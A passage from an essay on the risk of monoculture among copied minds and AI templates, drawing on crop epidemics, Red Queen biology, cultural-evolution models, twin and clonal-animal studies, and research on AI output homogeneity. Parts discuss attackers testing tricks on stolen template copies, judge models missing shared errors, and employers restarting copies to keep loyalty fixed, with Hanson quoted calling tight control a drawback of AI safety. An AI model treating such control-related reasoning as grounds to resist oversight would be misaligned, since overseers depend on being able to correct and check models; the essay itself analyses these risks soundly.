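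*Reconsidering the Lessons Learned from the 1970 Southern Corn Leaf Blight Epidemic* (2024) treats the epidemic as an unlucky result of a useful invention, rather than the blunder by breeders it is usually described as, and credits public research with ending it in a single year. Bauer considered the weather the most important factor, although farmers planted more resistant seed in 1971 than expected. A cool, dry spell from mid-July to mid-August held the fungus back. About 55% of the acreage in the Corn Belt still had slight or mild infections that year, but yields set a record.

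### Two banana monocultures

The banana export trade began with one clone, Gros Michel. By 1890, growers in Costa Rica and Panama had noticed a wilting disease caused by a soil fungus, later named Panama disease. They cleared new land, but often brought the fungus along in infected planting material. By the 1960s, Gros Michel had collapsed as an export crop. *Worse Comes to Worst* (Ordonez, Seidl and colleagues, 2015) describes how the industry replaced it with Cavendish, a resistant banana that had survived as a curiosity in British botanical gardens and in a fruit company's collection in Honduras.

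The industry had replaced one monoculture with another. A different strain of the fungus, Tropical Race 4 or TR4, began killing Cavendish plants in Taiwan in the late 1960s, though researchers did not identify it as the cause until 1994. By 2015 it may have affected 100,000 hectares. Samples from Jordan, Lebanon, Pakistan and the Philippines were so similar that Ordonez and colleagues concluded that a single clone was spreading. The fungus can survive in soil for more than 40 years, according to *Transgenic Cavendish bananas with resistance to Fusarium wilt tropical race 4*.

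TR4 has reached Ecuador, the largest banana exporter. Inspectors suspected an outbreak on a seven-hectare farm in September 2025 and confirmed it that December (EPPO, *Fusarium oxysporum f. sp. cubense Tropical race 4 is officially confirmed*, 2026). The government declared an emergency and reported that it had contained the outbreak. In July 2026 the authorities confirmed a second case, on a property bordering the first farm (Espinoza Gutiérrez, *Ecuador confirms second TR4 case, activates massive nationwide contingency plan*, 2026). Both outbreaks were still being monitored in late September (Agualongo Cruz, *A un año del Fusarium R4T, Ecuador reporta cumplimiento del 96,75%*, 2026).

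Cavendish still supplies more than 99% of banana exports (Gutiérrez, 2026, *Chiquita sees banana breakthrough with breedable Cavendish*). The United Nations estimates that world banana exports rose by about 6% in 2025, to more than 20.8 million tonnes (FreshPlaza, *Philippine banana exports rise 26% as Asia lifts global trade*). The Philippines became the second-largest exporter again even though TR4 had affected some 15,500 hectares in its Davao region (PortCalls, *PH back as #2 global banana exporter in 2025*). The collapse that people have predicted for decades has not happened yet, though Gros Michel also took some 70 years to fail.

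Cavendish bananas are hard to improve by breeding because they are almost sterile. In October 2026 the fruit company Chiquita announced a fully fertile Cavendish breeding line in *Yellowdish, The Fertile Cavendish Breeding Line*. Breeders could cross this line with resistant bananas, but they would still need to produce a fruit that growers and shoppers accept.

### The Red Queen hypothesis

*Coevolving parasites and population size shape the evolution of mating behaviour* describes the Red Queen hypothesis, a general theory in biology that parasites adapt to the most common kinds of host, so rare kinds do better. The hypothesis is named after the character in *Through the Looking-Glass* who has to keep running to stay in the same place.

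Suppose spores from each infected plant reach 20 others at random, and a strain of fungus can infect only one variety. If that variety makes up 90% of the field, each infection leads to 18 more. If it makes up 4%, each infection leads to only 0.8 on average, and the strain dies out. In general, when spores reach *R* plants and the variety's share of the field is *p*, the strain spreads only if

R × p > 1

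In a field divided equally among more than 20 varieties, no strain of this kind could spread, though a strain that could infect several varieties still might.

The Red Queen hypothesis may explain why most animals reproduce sexually. A female who reproduces alone has only daughters, so her line should grow twice as fast as that of a female whose offspring are half sons. If the hypothesis is right, sex makes up for this disadvantage by continually producing rare combinations of genes that the local parasites have not adapted to.

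The biologist Curtis Lively tested this in a New Zealand freshwater snail, *Potamopyrgus antipodarum*, in which some females mate and others clone themselves. Parasitic worms sterilise the snails they infect. In *Evidence from a New Zealand snail for the maintenance of sex by parasitism* (1987), Lively found more males, a sign of sexual reproduction, where the worms were more common. This pattern could have had other causes, so Lively and Mark Dybdahl later followed individual clones in one lake for several years. Infection rose in clones after they had become common. In the laboratory, worms from the lake also infected its common clones more easily than its rare ones.

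Levi Morran and colleagues ran a more direct test in 2011 with *Caenorhabditis elegans*, a tiny worm that can fertilise itself or mate with a male. They exposed populations to a lethal bacterium, *Serratia marcescens*. In some populations the bacterium could evolve along with the worms, and in others it was always the same unevolved stock. *Experimental Evolution with Caenorhabditis Nematodes*, a review, reports that mating became more frequent where the bacterium evolved, and that populations able only to fertilise themselves died out there. Where the bacterium didn't evolve, males disappeared. The advantage of mating therefore depended on the bacterium continuing to adapt, not just on it being lethal.

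Other experiments show limits to this result. Masri, Schulte and colleagues (2013) used a different bacterium and found that males became rarer because infection harmed them more (*Sex differences in host defence interfere with parasite-mediated selection for outcrossing*). Slowinski, Cho and colleagues (2023) warn that the hypothesis may apply only to very harmful parasites (*High parasite virulence necessary for the maintenance of host outcrossing*). A mild parasite doesn't harm its hosts enough for the benefits of sex to outweigh its drawbacks.

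### Mixed rice in Yunnan

Farmers can create some of the same protection by planting a mixture. Youyong Zhu and colleagues described the best-known trial in *Genetic diversity and disease control in rice* (2000). Farmers in China's Yunnan province liked to grow glutinous rice, which sells for a high price but often suffers from a fungal disease called rice blast. Zhu and colleagues had them plant single rows of glutinous rice between groups of four rows of more resistant hybrid rice. The trial covered 812 hectares in 1998 and 3,342 in 1999, with plots of each kind grown alone for comparison.

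In the mixed fields, blast on the glutinous rice was 94% less severe, and each clump of plants produced 89% more grain. The hybrid rice yielded about as much as it did alone. Farmers would have needed about 1.18 hectares of separate fields to grow what one mixed hectare produced. By the end of the trial they had stopped spraying against blast.

Distance explains part of the effect, because many spores from glutinous plants landed on hybrids they couldn't infect. Another part had nothing to do with genes, since the taller glutinous plants stood in drier air when shorter hybrids surrounded them. *Pathogen effectors and plant immunity determine specialization of the blast fungus* suggests another cause, that strains specialised on one kind of rice do poorly on the other. In any case, the trial put a vulnerable minority among resistant neighbours. A mixture of varieties that all lacked resistance,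 as Ireland's potatoes did, would not have had this protection.

Growers can also vary resistance without changing the product. In Japan, breeders developed lines of Koshihikari, a rice prized for its flavor, that taste alike but resist different strains of blast disease. *Long-term blast control in high eating quality rice using multilines* (Ishikawa, Kuroda and colleagues, 2022) reports that farmers in Niigata planted a mixture of these lines on 94,000 hectares in 2005. Researchers monitor which strains are spreading and adjust the proportions of seed to match. For copied minds, the equivalent would be several templates that do equally good work but fall for different tricks.

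Mixtures can help other crops too. Krupnik, Harun-Or-Rashid and colleagues (2024), in *Mix and manage*, found that mixing varieties can maintain wheat yields under heavy attack from wheat blast. This is useful in Bangladesh because seed of a resistant variety is scarce. But the varieties have to ripen together and suit the same harvest. *The variety mixture strategy assessed in a G × G experiment* also leaves open whether a fungus could evolve to overcome both defences in a mixture.

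### Clones that last

Some animals seem to have managed without sex for tens of millions of years. Bdelloid rotifers, microscopic animals that live in ponds and damp moss, have split into hundreds of species in that time, and nobody has confirmed a male. They can escape disease in an unusual way, by drying out. In *Anciently asexual bdelloid rotifers escape lethal fungal parasites by drying up and blowing away* (2010), Christopher Wilson and Paul Sherman showed that a fungus could wipe out whole laboratory populations, but that rotifers could survive long drying better than the fungus could. Wind can then carry the dry animals to places without the fungus.

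Bdelloids, however, have picked up many genes from bacteria, fungi and plants, and some genetic studies suggest that they occasionally exchange genes with one another, so they are not a pure case of copying. Most other asexual animals belong to young lineages with close sexual relatives, which suggests that asexual lineages usually die out early. Individual clones can still live a long time. Pando, an aspen in Utah with tens of thousands of trunks on one root system, is thousands of years old by most estimates.

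Parasites can succeed as clones too. Yoshida and colleagues found that one lineage of potato blight caused the 19th-century epidemic and lasted more than 50 years. A clone does well while nothing around it has adapted to it, and the potatoes of the time had no effective resistance.

Farmers keep choosing uniform crops because they usually earn more from them. Suppose a uniform crop earns 10% more than a mixture in a normal year, but has a 5% chance each year of losing half its harvest. Its average income is 1.10 × (0.95 + 0.05 × 0.5), or about 7% more than the mixture's, so planting it makes sense for a farmer who can borrow to get through a bad year. A country that depends on the same crop for food may have a harder time surviving that year. Even in China, where the Yunnan trial took place, farmers planted larger and larger areas with single improved varieties over about 30 years, according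 to *Genetic differentiation and restricted gene flow in rice landraces from Yunnan, China*.

### How far copied minds resemble crops

Correcting a stored template takes far less time than replacing a crop. Seed companies needed a growing season to produce more resistant maize. But the owner of a template has to know what to correct. Irish farmers could see the blight in 1845, but Ó Gráda writes that nobody found a reliable defence until the 1890s.

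Owners can also restart copies that an attack has destroyed, but these will fail again if the attack is still going on, just as a new Cavendish plant will die in soil that contains TR4. Restarting the copies can't bring back money they paid to a thief or secrets they gave away.

Isolation should work better for software than for plants, which share soil, wind and water, because an owner can run a copy on a machine with no network connection. Many jobs make this impractical. A lawyer's copy, for example, has to read documents that strangers send. Isolation also doesn't fix a flaw that was in the template from the start. And owners can spread problems themselves through a faulty update, as banana growers spread disease through infected plants.

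But a human attacker can work much faster than evolution. The Texas cytoplasm was widely used for most of a decade before Race T caused an epidemic, and no one was trying to create that fungus. Someone who stole a template could test millions of tricks on private copies and use only the one that worked. Such an attacker also chooses targets, so the formula for random spores doesn't apply. A rare template is worth attacking if it guards a bank, though common ones would still attract more effort overall.

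Copies also lack a natural source of new types. Sexual species produce new combinations of genes in every generation, whereas the owner of a template has to pay to scan another person or train another model. Separate experience might make copies differ, but they might all still have the template's original weakness. After a failure, employers might all switch to the next-best template, as the banana trade did.

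Parasites are also a poor model for failures that involve no enemy, such as the accountant's misunderstanding of the pension rule. Knight and Leveson's programs are better evidence about such mistakes.

This comparison shows that uniform populations don't always collapse and that a rare template isn't necessarily safe. Other lessons from crops still apply to templates because they don't depend on how diseases spread. An assessor should group templates by the weaknesses they share, since potatoes with different names had the same lack of resistance and maize hybrids with different parents had the same cytoplasm. Employers should also keep another way to do essential work, because the same blight killed far more people where they had nothing else to eat. The Texas cytoplasm had an excellent record until Race T appeared, so a template's long record of good work is weak evidence of safety if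 nobody has yet had the means or the motive to attack it.

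## Judging the effect on invention and culture

A population of copies could stop improving even if it escaped every disaster. People invent by trying many things, keeping what works and teaching it to others. Copying would make the teaching almost perfect, since an owner can duplicate a skilled worker without losing any of the skill. But it might also reduce the number of different things that anyone tries.

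### Henrich's model of skill

In *Demography and Cultural Evolution*, Henrich (2004) tried to explain why Tasmanians had so few tools. Rising seas cut the island off from Australia between 12,000 and 10,000 years ago. When Europeans arrived, the Tasmanians had about 24 kinds of tool, while Aboriginal Australians across the strait had nearly all of those and hundreds more. Bone tools had disappeared from the island about 3,500 years ago.

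In Henrich's model, every learner tries to copy the most skilled person of the previous generation. Most do worse than the expert, typically by an amount *L*, because they see only part of what the expert knows. But their results also vary, with a spread *d*, and a few learners surpass the expert through luck or experiment. The next generation copies the best of these. In each generation, average skill changes by

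change = d × (ln N + 0.577) − L

Here *N* is the number of learners who share information and ln is the natural logarithm. The constant 0.577 comes from the distribution Henrich assumed for the attempts. Because of the logarithm, doubling the population adds only 0.69*d* to the gain, whereas doubling the spread of attempts doubles the whole gain.

A population keeps a skill only if the gain is at least as large as the loss. If *L* is eight times *d*, keeping the skill takes about 1,670 learners, so a population of 4,000 would slowly improve and one of 1,000 would slowly lose the skill. If *L* is only five times *d*, about 83 learners are enough. Henrich thinks this is why the Tasmanians' stone tools improved slightly while more difficult technologies disappeared.

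Copies lose almost nothing in transmission, so a craft that would need thousands of human learners to survive could last indefinitely in one stored file. But Henrich points out that perfect replication would make both *L* and *d* zero, and then skill would never change. Any improvement has to come from what the copies do once they are running, and they may try much the same things.

The formula gives a rough idea of how much this matters. Suppose each copy's attempt has one part that all the copies share and another part of its own, and let *r* be the correlation between two copies' attempts. Only the separate parts give an employer anything to choose between. If they have the shape Henrich assumed, *N* copies improve about as fast as this many independent learners:

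N^√(1 − r)

A billion copies are equivalent to about 2.3 million independent learners if their correlation is 0.5, about 700 if it is 0.9, and about eight if it is 0.99. Similarity therefore harms invention less than it harms judgement. At a correlation of 0.5, a billion copies are equivalent to only two judges when an employer averages their answers, but to millions of inventors when the employer can pick out the best attempt.

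### The dispute over population size

Vaesen, Collard and colleagues reject Henrich's explanation in *Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity* (2016). They first object to his assumption that everyone copies the most skilled person. Studies of small-scale societies suggest that children learn mainly from their parents, and in simulations where they learn only from parents, larger populations are no more skilled. Henrich had already considered the case where people sometimes copy their parents and sometimes the most skilled person. This slows the change but leaves the critical population size the same, so his result fails only if hardly anyone copies the most skilled person.

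Vaesen and colleagues also dispute the history. They argue that bone points are the only kind of artefact archaeologists can show the Tasmanians gave up, and that these were easier to make than the woven baskets and seaworthy canoes the Tasmanians kept making. They also counted eight studies that had tested population size against at least one rival explanation, such as environmental risk, and only two of these found that population size mattered.

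The evidence is mixed even within this group of critics. Collard, Ruttle and colleagues (2013) had earlier studied 40 farming and herding societies in *Population Size and Cultural Evolution in Nonindustrial Food-Producing Societies* and found that larger populations had more varied and more complex tools. Derex, Perreault and Boyd (2018), in *Divide and conquer*, add that the theory concerns how many people share information, and that a census of one group misses its contacts with others. In laboratory experiments, where researchers control those contacts, larger groups produce more complex results.

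The objection about parents is weak for copies, because an employer who trains many copies, keeps the best and runs it in large numbers does exactly what Henrich assumed. But the number of copies is still a poor guide to the number of inventors. *Effective population size for culturally evolving traits* reports that when many people learn from one source, the effective population can be much smaller than the actual one, and a template is an extreme case of this.

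### Derex and Boyd's partly connected groups

Henrich's model measures skill on a single scale, so it can't represent a population that improves steadily in one direction while missing a better one. In *Partial connectivity increases cultural accumulation within groups*, Derex and Boyd (2016) designed an experiment in which this could happen. They put 144 students into 24 groups of six and asked each student to mix remedies for an imaginary virus, using three ingredients at a time. Some mixtures unlocked a new ingredient, which made better mixtures possible. The discoveries formed two separate sequences, and nobody could get past the third step of either without combining the third ingredients of both.

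In half the groups, every player saw what the other five had made after each of the 72 trials. In the other half, the players worked in three isolated pairs for 36 trials, and then individuals took turns visiting other pairs for three trials at a time.

The fully connected groups did better at first, but none of the 12 found both third-step ingredients. Seven of the 12 partly connected groups did, and all seven then combined them. When one player discovered a better ingredient, the players who could see it adopted it within two trials almost 70% of the time. A fully connected group therefore soon settled on one line, and exploring the other would have lowered its scores for a while. The fully connected groups reached their best remedy after only 35 trials on average.

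The failures among the partly connected groups are just as relevant to copies. In three of the five groups that failed, all three pairs happened to follow the same line. If each pair chose at random, we would expect this in a quarter of groups, or three out of 12. If the pairs were instead copies of a template that chose the first line 90% of the time, all three would follow the same line in 73% of groups. Separating teams therefore helps only if they would explore different things when left alone.

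An earlier experiment by Mason and Watts had found the opposite, that better-connected groups did better on a difficult search. Derex and Boyd attribute the difference to the task. Mason and Watts's players could jump to any point on a map at any time, so they could always leave a poor area, whereas most inventions depend on earlier ones. *Network structure shapes the impact of diversity in collective learning* likewise notes that fewer connections can help with complex tasks, but says studies disagree about whether differences between members help.

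Isolation has a drawback in human populations because small groups forget. Derex and colleagues (2018) modelled a divided population whose members made more errors when copying more complex inventions. Intermediate division worked best, because one big group could preserve complex inventions but explored few lines of invention, while very small groups explored many but couldn't preserve what they found. Copies of a stored template would not forget in this way, so their owner could keep teams apart for longer than would be wise with people.

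### Hong and Page's theorem

Hong and Page made the bolder claim that "diversity trumps ability" in *Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers* (2004). Their simulation placed 2,000 random values between 0 and 100 in a circle and gave each solver three step lengths, such as 1, 4 and 11. A solver moved whenever one of its steps led to a higher value and stopped when none did. The next member of the group then continued from that point. Ten solvers picked at random reached an average of 94.5, compared with 92.6 for the ten that did best individually. The best solvers had similar steps, so they tended to get stuck in the same places.

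Hong and Page also proved a theorem, which rests on four assumptions:

- No solver ever moves to a worse solution, and a second turn from its stopping point gets it no further.
- No solver reaches the best solution from every starting point.
- From any other solution, at least one solver can find an improvement.
- One solver is better on average than all the rest.

Under these conditions, for some group sizes, a group drawn at random will outperform an equally large group of the best solvers from a larger draw.

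In *Does Diversity Trump Ability?* (2014), the mathematician Abigail Thompson showed that the theorem is false as stated, because it needs a further condition ruling out ties between solutions. She argues that the corrected theorem is trivial. Suppose each throw of a die picks one of six solvers. Fifty throws will almost certainly include all six, and the theorem's assumptions guarantee that all six together find the best solution. Picking the best fifty solvers from 10,000 throws will almost certainly give fifty copies of the top solver, which get stuck wherever one copy would.

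Thompson concluded that the theorem is irrelevant to hiring, because an employer would need to clone the job applicants in large numbers. An employer could do that with templates. But the theorem also assumes that fifty copies achieve no more than one. In Thompson's example, ten copies of an algorithm painting a house would paint the same wall ten times, while ten people would probably divide up the work. Copies of a mind could divide it up too, so the theorem describes them only where they all have the same blind spot.

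The simulation has held up better than the theorem, though it covers a narrow kind of problem. Grim, Singer and colleagues (2019), in *Diversity, Ability, and Expertise in Epistemic Communities*, repeated it with groups of nine, and the random group won on 97.6% of 1,000 sets of values. They pointed out that random values rule out expertise, because the best solver for one set is merely lucky and its success doesn't predict how it will do on the next. When they made neighbouring values similar, so that skill carried over between problems, groups of the best solvers usually won. *Fatal errors and misuse of mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem* (2023) also concludes that "ability trumps diversity" in a similar framework without clones. *Modeling cognitive diversity in group problem solving* argues that diversity may sometimes beat ability, but that these models can't reliably show when.

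Employers would presumably choose templates for their record on many problems, so those templates would be more like Grim and colleagues' experts than like lucky solvers. Hong and Page's work therefore gives a reason to add a second good template that gets stuck in different places, but no reason to replace an excellent template with random ones.

### Which ideas AI models leave out

Today's models tend to produce the same ideas. In 2025, Jiang and colleagues found that individual models repeated themselves and different models gave similar answers across a wide range of real-world requests. This fits what Ballestero and colleagues found when they asked models to name cities and colours.

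Peter, Simperl and Devlin (2026), in *Narrowing the Horizon*, looked at which ideas disappear. They compared the base versions of eight families of open models, trained only to predict text, with the versions later trained as assistants. Each model answered each of 64 variations of a question about the best way to deal with climate change fifty times. Another model picked out the key terms, and the researchers sorted these into 48 topics.

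The assistants mentioned a narrower range of topics than the base models, and the range was narrower still in the larger assistants. The odds of mentioning renewable energy were about 45 times as high in the large assistants as in the base models, an increase that would take a topic from 20% of answers to about 92%. Social and political approaches and alternative economic systems became much rarer. When Peter and colleagues asked about poverty and homelessness, the assistants favoured universal basic income and retraining but seldom mentioned reforms affecting landlords.

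Two remedies helped somewhat. Telling a model to brainstorm first brought back some of the missing topics, but the rarest mostly stayed rare. ClimateGPT, a model that specialises in climate questions, stayed closest to the base models.

These results call for some caution. Peter and colleagues asked for the "best" or "most promising" approach, often in one sentence, so a model that gave the same answer every time may simply have been consistent. They compared the trained models with base models, not people, and they acknowledge that some of what training removes should be removed. They also used cheaper models, such as GPT-5-Nano and Claude Haiku, because sampling the most capable ones so many times would have cost too much. Still, the same topics became rarer in models from several developers, so switching developers might not have restored them.

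### Same code, different approaches

Even if a model gives people similar suggestions, their finished work may differ, because they choose what to ask for and what to keep. Burtch (2026), in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Monoculture*, studied 61,565 programs submitted between 2019 and mid-2026 to 285 contests on Kaggle, a machine-learning competition website. Everyone in a contest works on the same problem, so their solutions are easy to compare.

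Burtch began with the random seed, an arbitrary number that lets others reproduce a program's results. Programmers have long liked 42, after a joke in a Douglas Adams novel. Among programs that set a seed, the share using the number 42 rose from about 42% in November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, to 92% by May 2026.

To see whether the convergence went deeper, Burtch compared the literal text of the programs and, using a language model's numerical summaries, what the programs were meant to do. The text grew more alike after ChatGPT's release, even among contestants who had competed before the release, and most strongly in routine matters such as variable names, loading data and drawing charts. Burtch found no significant change in how similar the approaches were, and contestants' use of machine-learning algorithms did not converge.

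The result for approaches is less certain than that for text. Its confidence interval includes a decline as large as the one in the text, though the two measures use different scales. In Burtch's estimates, contests with a larger share of AI-written code also had slightly more similar approaches.

Burtch's explanation is that contestants chose the algorithm themselves and left the details to the model, so the algorithms stayed varied even as the details became uniform. Kaggle's leaderboards also reward people for finding something that others have missed. If this explanation is right, the finding gives little reason to expect similar variety from a workforce of copies, where a copy would choose the approach as well as the variable names, and another copy would often have given it the task.

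### Models as researchers

Copies that do research would often also have to judge one another's results. Kim and colleagues found that a model acting as a judge tends to mark a wrong answer as correct when it makes the same mistake itself, so a second copy may be a poor check on the first.

This tendency matters for Henrich's model, in which a population improves only because learners recognise the best attempt and imitate it. If copies both make and judge the attempts, they may reject an unusual success in favour of something familiar. The population would then benefit less from its size, even if the attempts varied widely.

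Yet single models have made major discoveries. In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved the unit distance conjecture, proposed by Paul Erdős in 1946, about how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. Nine outside mathematicians verified the proof, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning...* (May 2026).

This is strong evidence against the idea that a template can only recombine what people already think. But mathematics suits copies particularly well, because one correct proof is enough however many other copies fail, and a checker can recognise it without sharing the author's taste. An employer who wants a better novel or a new research question has no such test and must rely on judges who might all like the same things.

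The discovery also took place in a world full of human mathematicians. The model added a new way of thinking to a varied population, and helped for the same reason a second template might. We can't infer from its success how much invention would suffer if that model, or any other, replaced most of the population.

### Hanson on cultural drift

An inventor can try a new tool alone, but only a group can adopt a new rule about when to marry or whom to admire. In *Cultural Drift Of Digital Minds*, Hanson argues that such norms and status markers improve mainly through selection between whole cultures. Cultures with harmful norms shrink or copy their neighbours, and those with useful norms spread. This requires many different cultures, strong selection between them, and not too much change in norms from other causes, which Hanson calls drift.

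Hanson thinks all three conditions have worsened over the past few centuries. Cultures have become more alike, poverty and war destroy fewer of them, and norms change faster from within. As a result, norms may be drifting away from what helps a society survive. His main example is falling fertility, which he expects to shrink the population until innovation nearly stops. He calls the general argument plausible but not obvious. Falling fertility is weak evidence for it, because it is a single trend with many possible causes.

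The forecast for digital minds is mixed. Selection would probably become much stronger, because copying would push wages down to subsistence, where badly adapted groups fail quickly. Cheap communication, specialisation and crowding into cities would make cultures more alike, but groups might also adapt to digital life in different ways, which would create new variety. Hanson sees no reason to expect digital minds' natural rate of drift to be very different, relative to their faster pace of change. But humans might control them too tightly for them to form their own cultures, which he considers a neglected drawback of efforts to make AI safe.

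A template monoculture would make the hopeful side of this forecast less likely. Strong selection needs alternatives, and clans descended from a few similar people might offer very few. Selection would also favour whatever made a clan profitable, which might not help a society last. If every surviving clan accepted very short lives, for example, competition could hardly reverse this, because there would be no clan with a different attitude to replace them.

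Owners can limit drift in a way no human society has been able to, by restarting a clan from a file saved before its norms began to change. But the old norms may not suit the new conditions any better, and somebody has to decide which changes were mistakes.

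## Checking whether copies grow apart on their own

Two copies of a lawyer are identical only at the moment of copying. After ten years in different branches of law, they will have different memories, skills and friends, and perhaps different politics. A clan of a billion copies might therefore become varied on its own, and counting it as a single template would overstate the danger. This is the most hopeful answer to the worry about monoculture, because nobody would have to do anything. It fails if employers restart the copies before they have changed much, or if the copies keep their shared weaknesses as they change.

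### Hanson's comparison with twins

Hanson expected copies to grow apart partly on purpose. In 1994 he wrote that an upload in a million-copy family "should try all the harder to be ...". He based this on a claim that identical twins who live together differ much more from each other than twins raised apart, presumably because twins who share a home want separate identities.

He cited no study. Two small ones, from 1937 and 1962, had found such a pattern in personality, but larger studies have not. In *Personality Similarity in Twins Reared Apart and Together*, Tellegen, Bouchard and colleagues (1988) gave a personality questionnaire to 217 pairs of identical twins raised together and 44 pairs raised apart, along with fraternal twins. Sharing a family had a negligible effect on 12 of the 14 traits. *Sources of human psychological differences* (1990) reports that identical twins reared apart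 are about as similar in personality, interests and social attitudes as those reared together.

Where contact does seem to matter, it is associated with greater similarity. *Social Contact and Sibling Similarity* (1990) found that twins who live together for longer, or stay in closer touch afterwards, are more alike on some traits. *Does contact lead to similarity or similarity to contact?* replies that twins may keep in touch because they are alike. Neither explanation supports Hanson. *Classroom Placement and Twins' Social Behaviors in Elementary School* (Garon-Carrier, Bégin and colleagues, 2021) followed 560 pairs of twins in Montreal and found that those who shared a classroom behaved slightly more alike on some measures. Some of that similarity could be due to the same teacher rating both twins in a shared classroom.

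Critics' main objection to the research on separated twins makes Hanson's claim less likely. *Separated twins and the genetics of personality differences* (2001) argues that studies of volunteers attract pairs who are unusually alike. If so, twins who grow up apart are less similar than the published figures suggest, but Hanson's claim requires them to be more similar.

Twins are an imperfect guide to copies because a twin has to differ from only one other person, while a copy in a large clan would find that thousands of others had already taken up the same hobby. Wanting to be different may also not be enough. When Ballestero and colleagues asked AI copies to differ from one another, the copies still often gave the same answer, though copies that could see the others' choices would presumably do better.

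Hanson offered the argument to explain why the values of uploads would evolve quickly, not as a cure for uniformity. Investors would look for the capable copies with the most extreme and pliable values, because those were most likely to repay a loan, and finance more of them. If copies differed, investors would therefore select among them, and the next generation might be as uniform as the last.

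### Genetically identical mice and fish

Animals allow a more controlled test. In 2013 Freund and colleagues put 40 female mice from one inbred strain into a large enclosure with several levels for three months. They tracked each mouse with a radio tag and 20 antennas, and calculated how evenly it spread its time over the enclosure. The variance between mice on this measure increased by a factor of 22 over the three months. Mice that covered the enclosure more evenly also grew more new neurons in the hippocampus, a part of the brain involved in memory, with a correlation of 0.46. Science in the Classroom's *New neurons stand out from the crowd* reproduces the paper with explanatory notes.

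The factor of 22 exaggerates how far the mice diverged, because it compares running totals over four periods. If every mouse had kept its first score, all the totals would have quadrupled and the variance would have risen 16-fold with no change in behaviour. But the mice did change, since early scores did not reliably predict how fast a mouse's total would grow later. *Individual behavioral trajectories shape whole-brain connectivity in mice* avoids the problem by averaging each mouse's scores separately for each block of 21 nights, and differences between its 38 mice still increased over 12 weeks. Some mice kept exploring as widely as before, while others settled down. Körholz, Zocher and colleagues (2018), in *Selective increases in inter-individual variability in response to environmental enrichment*, compared 40 mice in an enriched enclosure with 40 in standard cages and found that the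 enriched group varied more in only some traits.

Mice that share an enclosure affect one another, so these experiments can't show whether company makes them differ. Bierbach, Laskowski and Wolf (2017), in *Behavioural individuality in clonal fish arises despite near-identical rearing conditions*, tested this with the Amazon molly, an all-female fish whose young are clones of their mother. They raised 31 fish alone from birth, 31 with three siblings for the first week, and 32 with three siblings for the first four weeks. At seven weeks old, each fish swam four times in a bare circular tank, and the researchers measured how far it went in five minutes. Stable differences between individuals accounted for about 30% of the variation, even among fish raised alone. Company did not increase the differences, and the fish that had spent longest with siblings varied slightly less, though this could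 be chance. The result is weak evidence about people who want to be unlike their siblings, because fish may have no such wish.

A study of the same species shows why copies might diverge more slowly than clones. Laskowski, Bierbach and colleagues (2022), in *The emergence and development of behavioral individuality in clonal fish*, isolated 26 newborn mollies in identical tanks and photographed them every three seconds during the day for ten weeks. The fish already differed consistently in swimming speed on their first day, and the differences gradually widened. Although the fish had the same genes, they had not started life in the same state. Two copies of a template would start in the same state, so only the later widening could apply to them.

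Pressure on a whole population may change its members without making them more or less varied. In *Born This Way*, Gallagher, Perkes and colleagues (2026) raised 107 mollies for four weeks, some in water carrying a predator's scent. The threat changed the fish's average behaviour but not how much individuals differed. Similarly, if a whole clan moved into a tougher trade, its members might all become more cautious in much the same way.

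The hopeful argument depends on different experiences producing different people, but the experiences responsible are hard to find. In *Nonshared environment*, Plomin (2024) reviews thirty years of research into why children from the same family differ in their mental health. Influences that siblings do not share, together with measurement error, account for at least half the variation, yet measurable events, such as differences in parenting, predict only 1% or 2%. In one study of identical twin pairs in which only one twin had suffered from major depression, a single event rarely explained why their lives had diverged. Plomin suggests that much of the difference may come from random noise in biological systems, or from how each person perceives events.

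If twins differ mainly because of biological noise, digital copies could diverge less than twins do. An emulation would have such noise only if its designers reproduced it, and two copies with the same inputs and no randomness would do exactly the same thing. But an employer can give copies far more varied lives than two children in one family have.

### Why employers would restart copies

Both the mice and the fish had weeks or months to diverge, but copies at work may not get that long. Shulman points out that people work much worse when they are tired, distracted or bored. An employer who saved an emulation at its best and used a fresh copy for each task might get several times as much work from it, at least on tasks under an hour. For longer jobs, the employer could let one copy learn the background, save it again, and divide the remaining work among copies of the new state.

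The other reason for restarting copies is to keep their values from changing. An employer can test a template's loyalty thoroughly, but the result applies to a working copy only while that copy still resembles the template. If each copy agrees to be deleted after a limited time, it can be replaced before its values can drift. The same method could keep loyalties uniform across a police force or an army.

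This requires copies who accept deletion, and Shulman thinks there would be enough of them. He cites a survey in which more than a third of philosophers accepted or leaned towards the view that a person survives if a machine destroys their body and builds a functionally identical one elsewhere. He concedes that the question is about one's own future self, not a sibling copy who carries on instead. But employers would need only a few willing templates, since they could copy them as often as they liked.

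Hanson disagreed in *Shulman On Superorgs*, a post on Overcoming Bias. He argued that copies adapt to the different tasks they do, and that there may be no easy way to merge what they have learned into one mind. An employer who keeps going back to a single version would lose many of these improvements, and the version that is best on average may be much worse at each task than a specialist. Hanson also doubts that a mind stores its values separately from everything else, so finding and removing differences in values could be difficult.

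These are good reasons to expect more than one template, but they don't imply much variety within a trade. In the same post, Hanson expects all the workers who do a given range of tasks to be copies of one intensely trained emulation. An employer could keep separate versions for shipping contracts and film rights, and still restart every shipping lawyer from the same file each Monday.

### How far copies drift between restarts

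A simple model shows how much the restart interval matters. Suppose a copy moves away from its template at a steady rate *v*, and its owner restarts it after a time *T*. If the owner staggers the restarts, the copies' ages are spread evenly between zero and *T*, so their average age is half of *T*. Their average distance from the template is

average spread = v × T / 2

A copy's distance from a fresh copy can be measured as the share of cases the two would decide differently. If that share grows by 0.2 percentage points a month, the average copy would decide 12% of cases differently with restarts every ten years, 1.2% with yearly restarts, and about 0.02% with weekly restarts. If an owner restarted every copy on the same day, the share would drop to zero and then climb to twice the average just before the next restart, so the result would depend on the date of measurement.

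Copies may change in random directions rather than drift steadily apart. Some changes would then cancel out, and the distance between copies would grow with the square root of time. Restarting copies every week instead of every ten years would reduce the spread to about 1/23 of its size, compared with 1/520 under steady drift. Frequent restarts would still make the clan more uniform, but copies would differ more in their first few days than they would under steady drift.

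The model is also easy to misapply, because copies can become very different from the template without becoming different from one another. Suppose an owner trains a thousand copies, saves the best one and restarts the whole clan from it. After ten such rounds the clan may be very different from the original person, yet its members are identical again after each restart. Only changes that differ from copy to copy should count towards *v*, which excludes a training course or update that every copy receives.

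### Skills, values and hidden flaws

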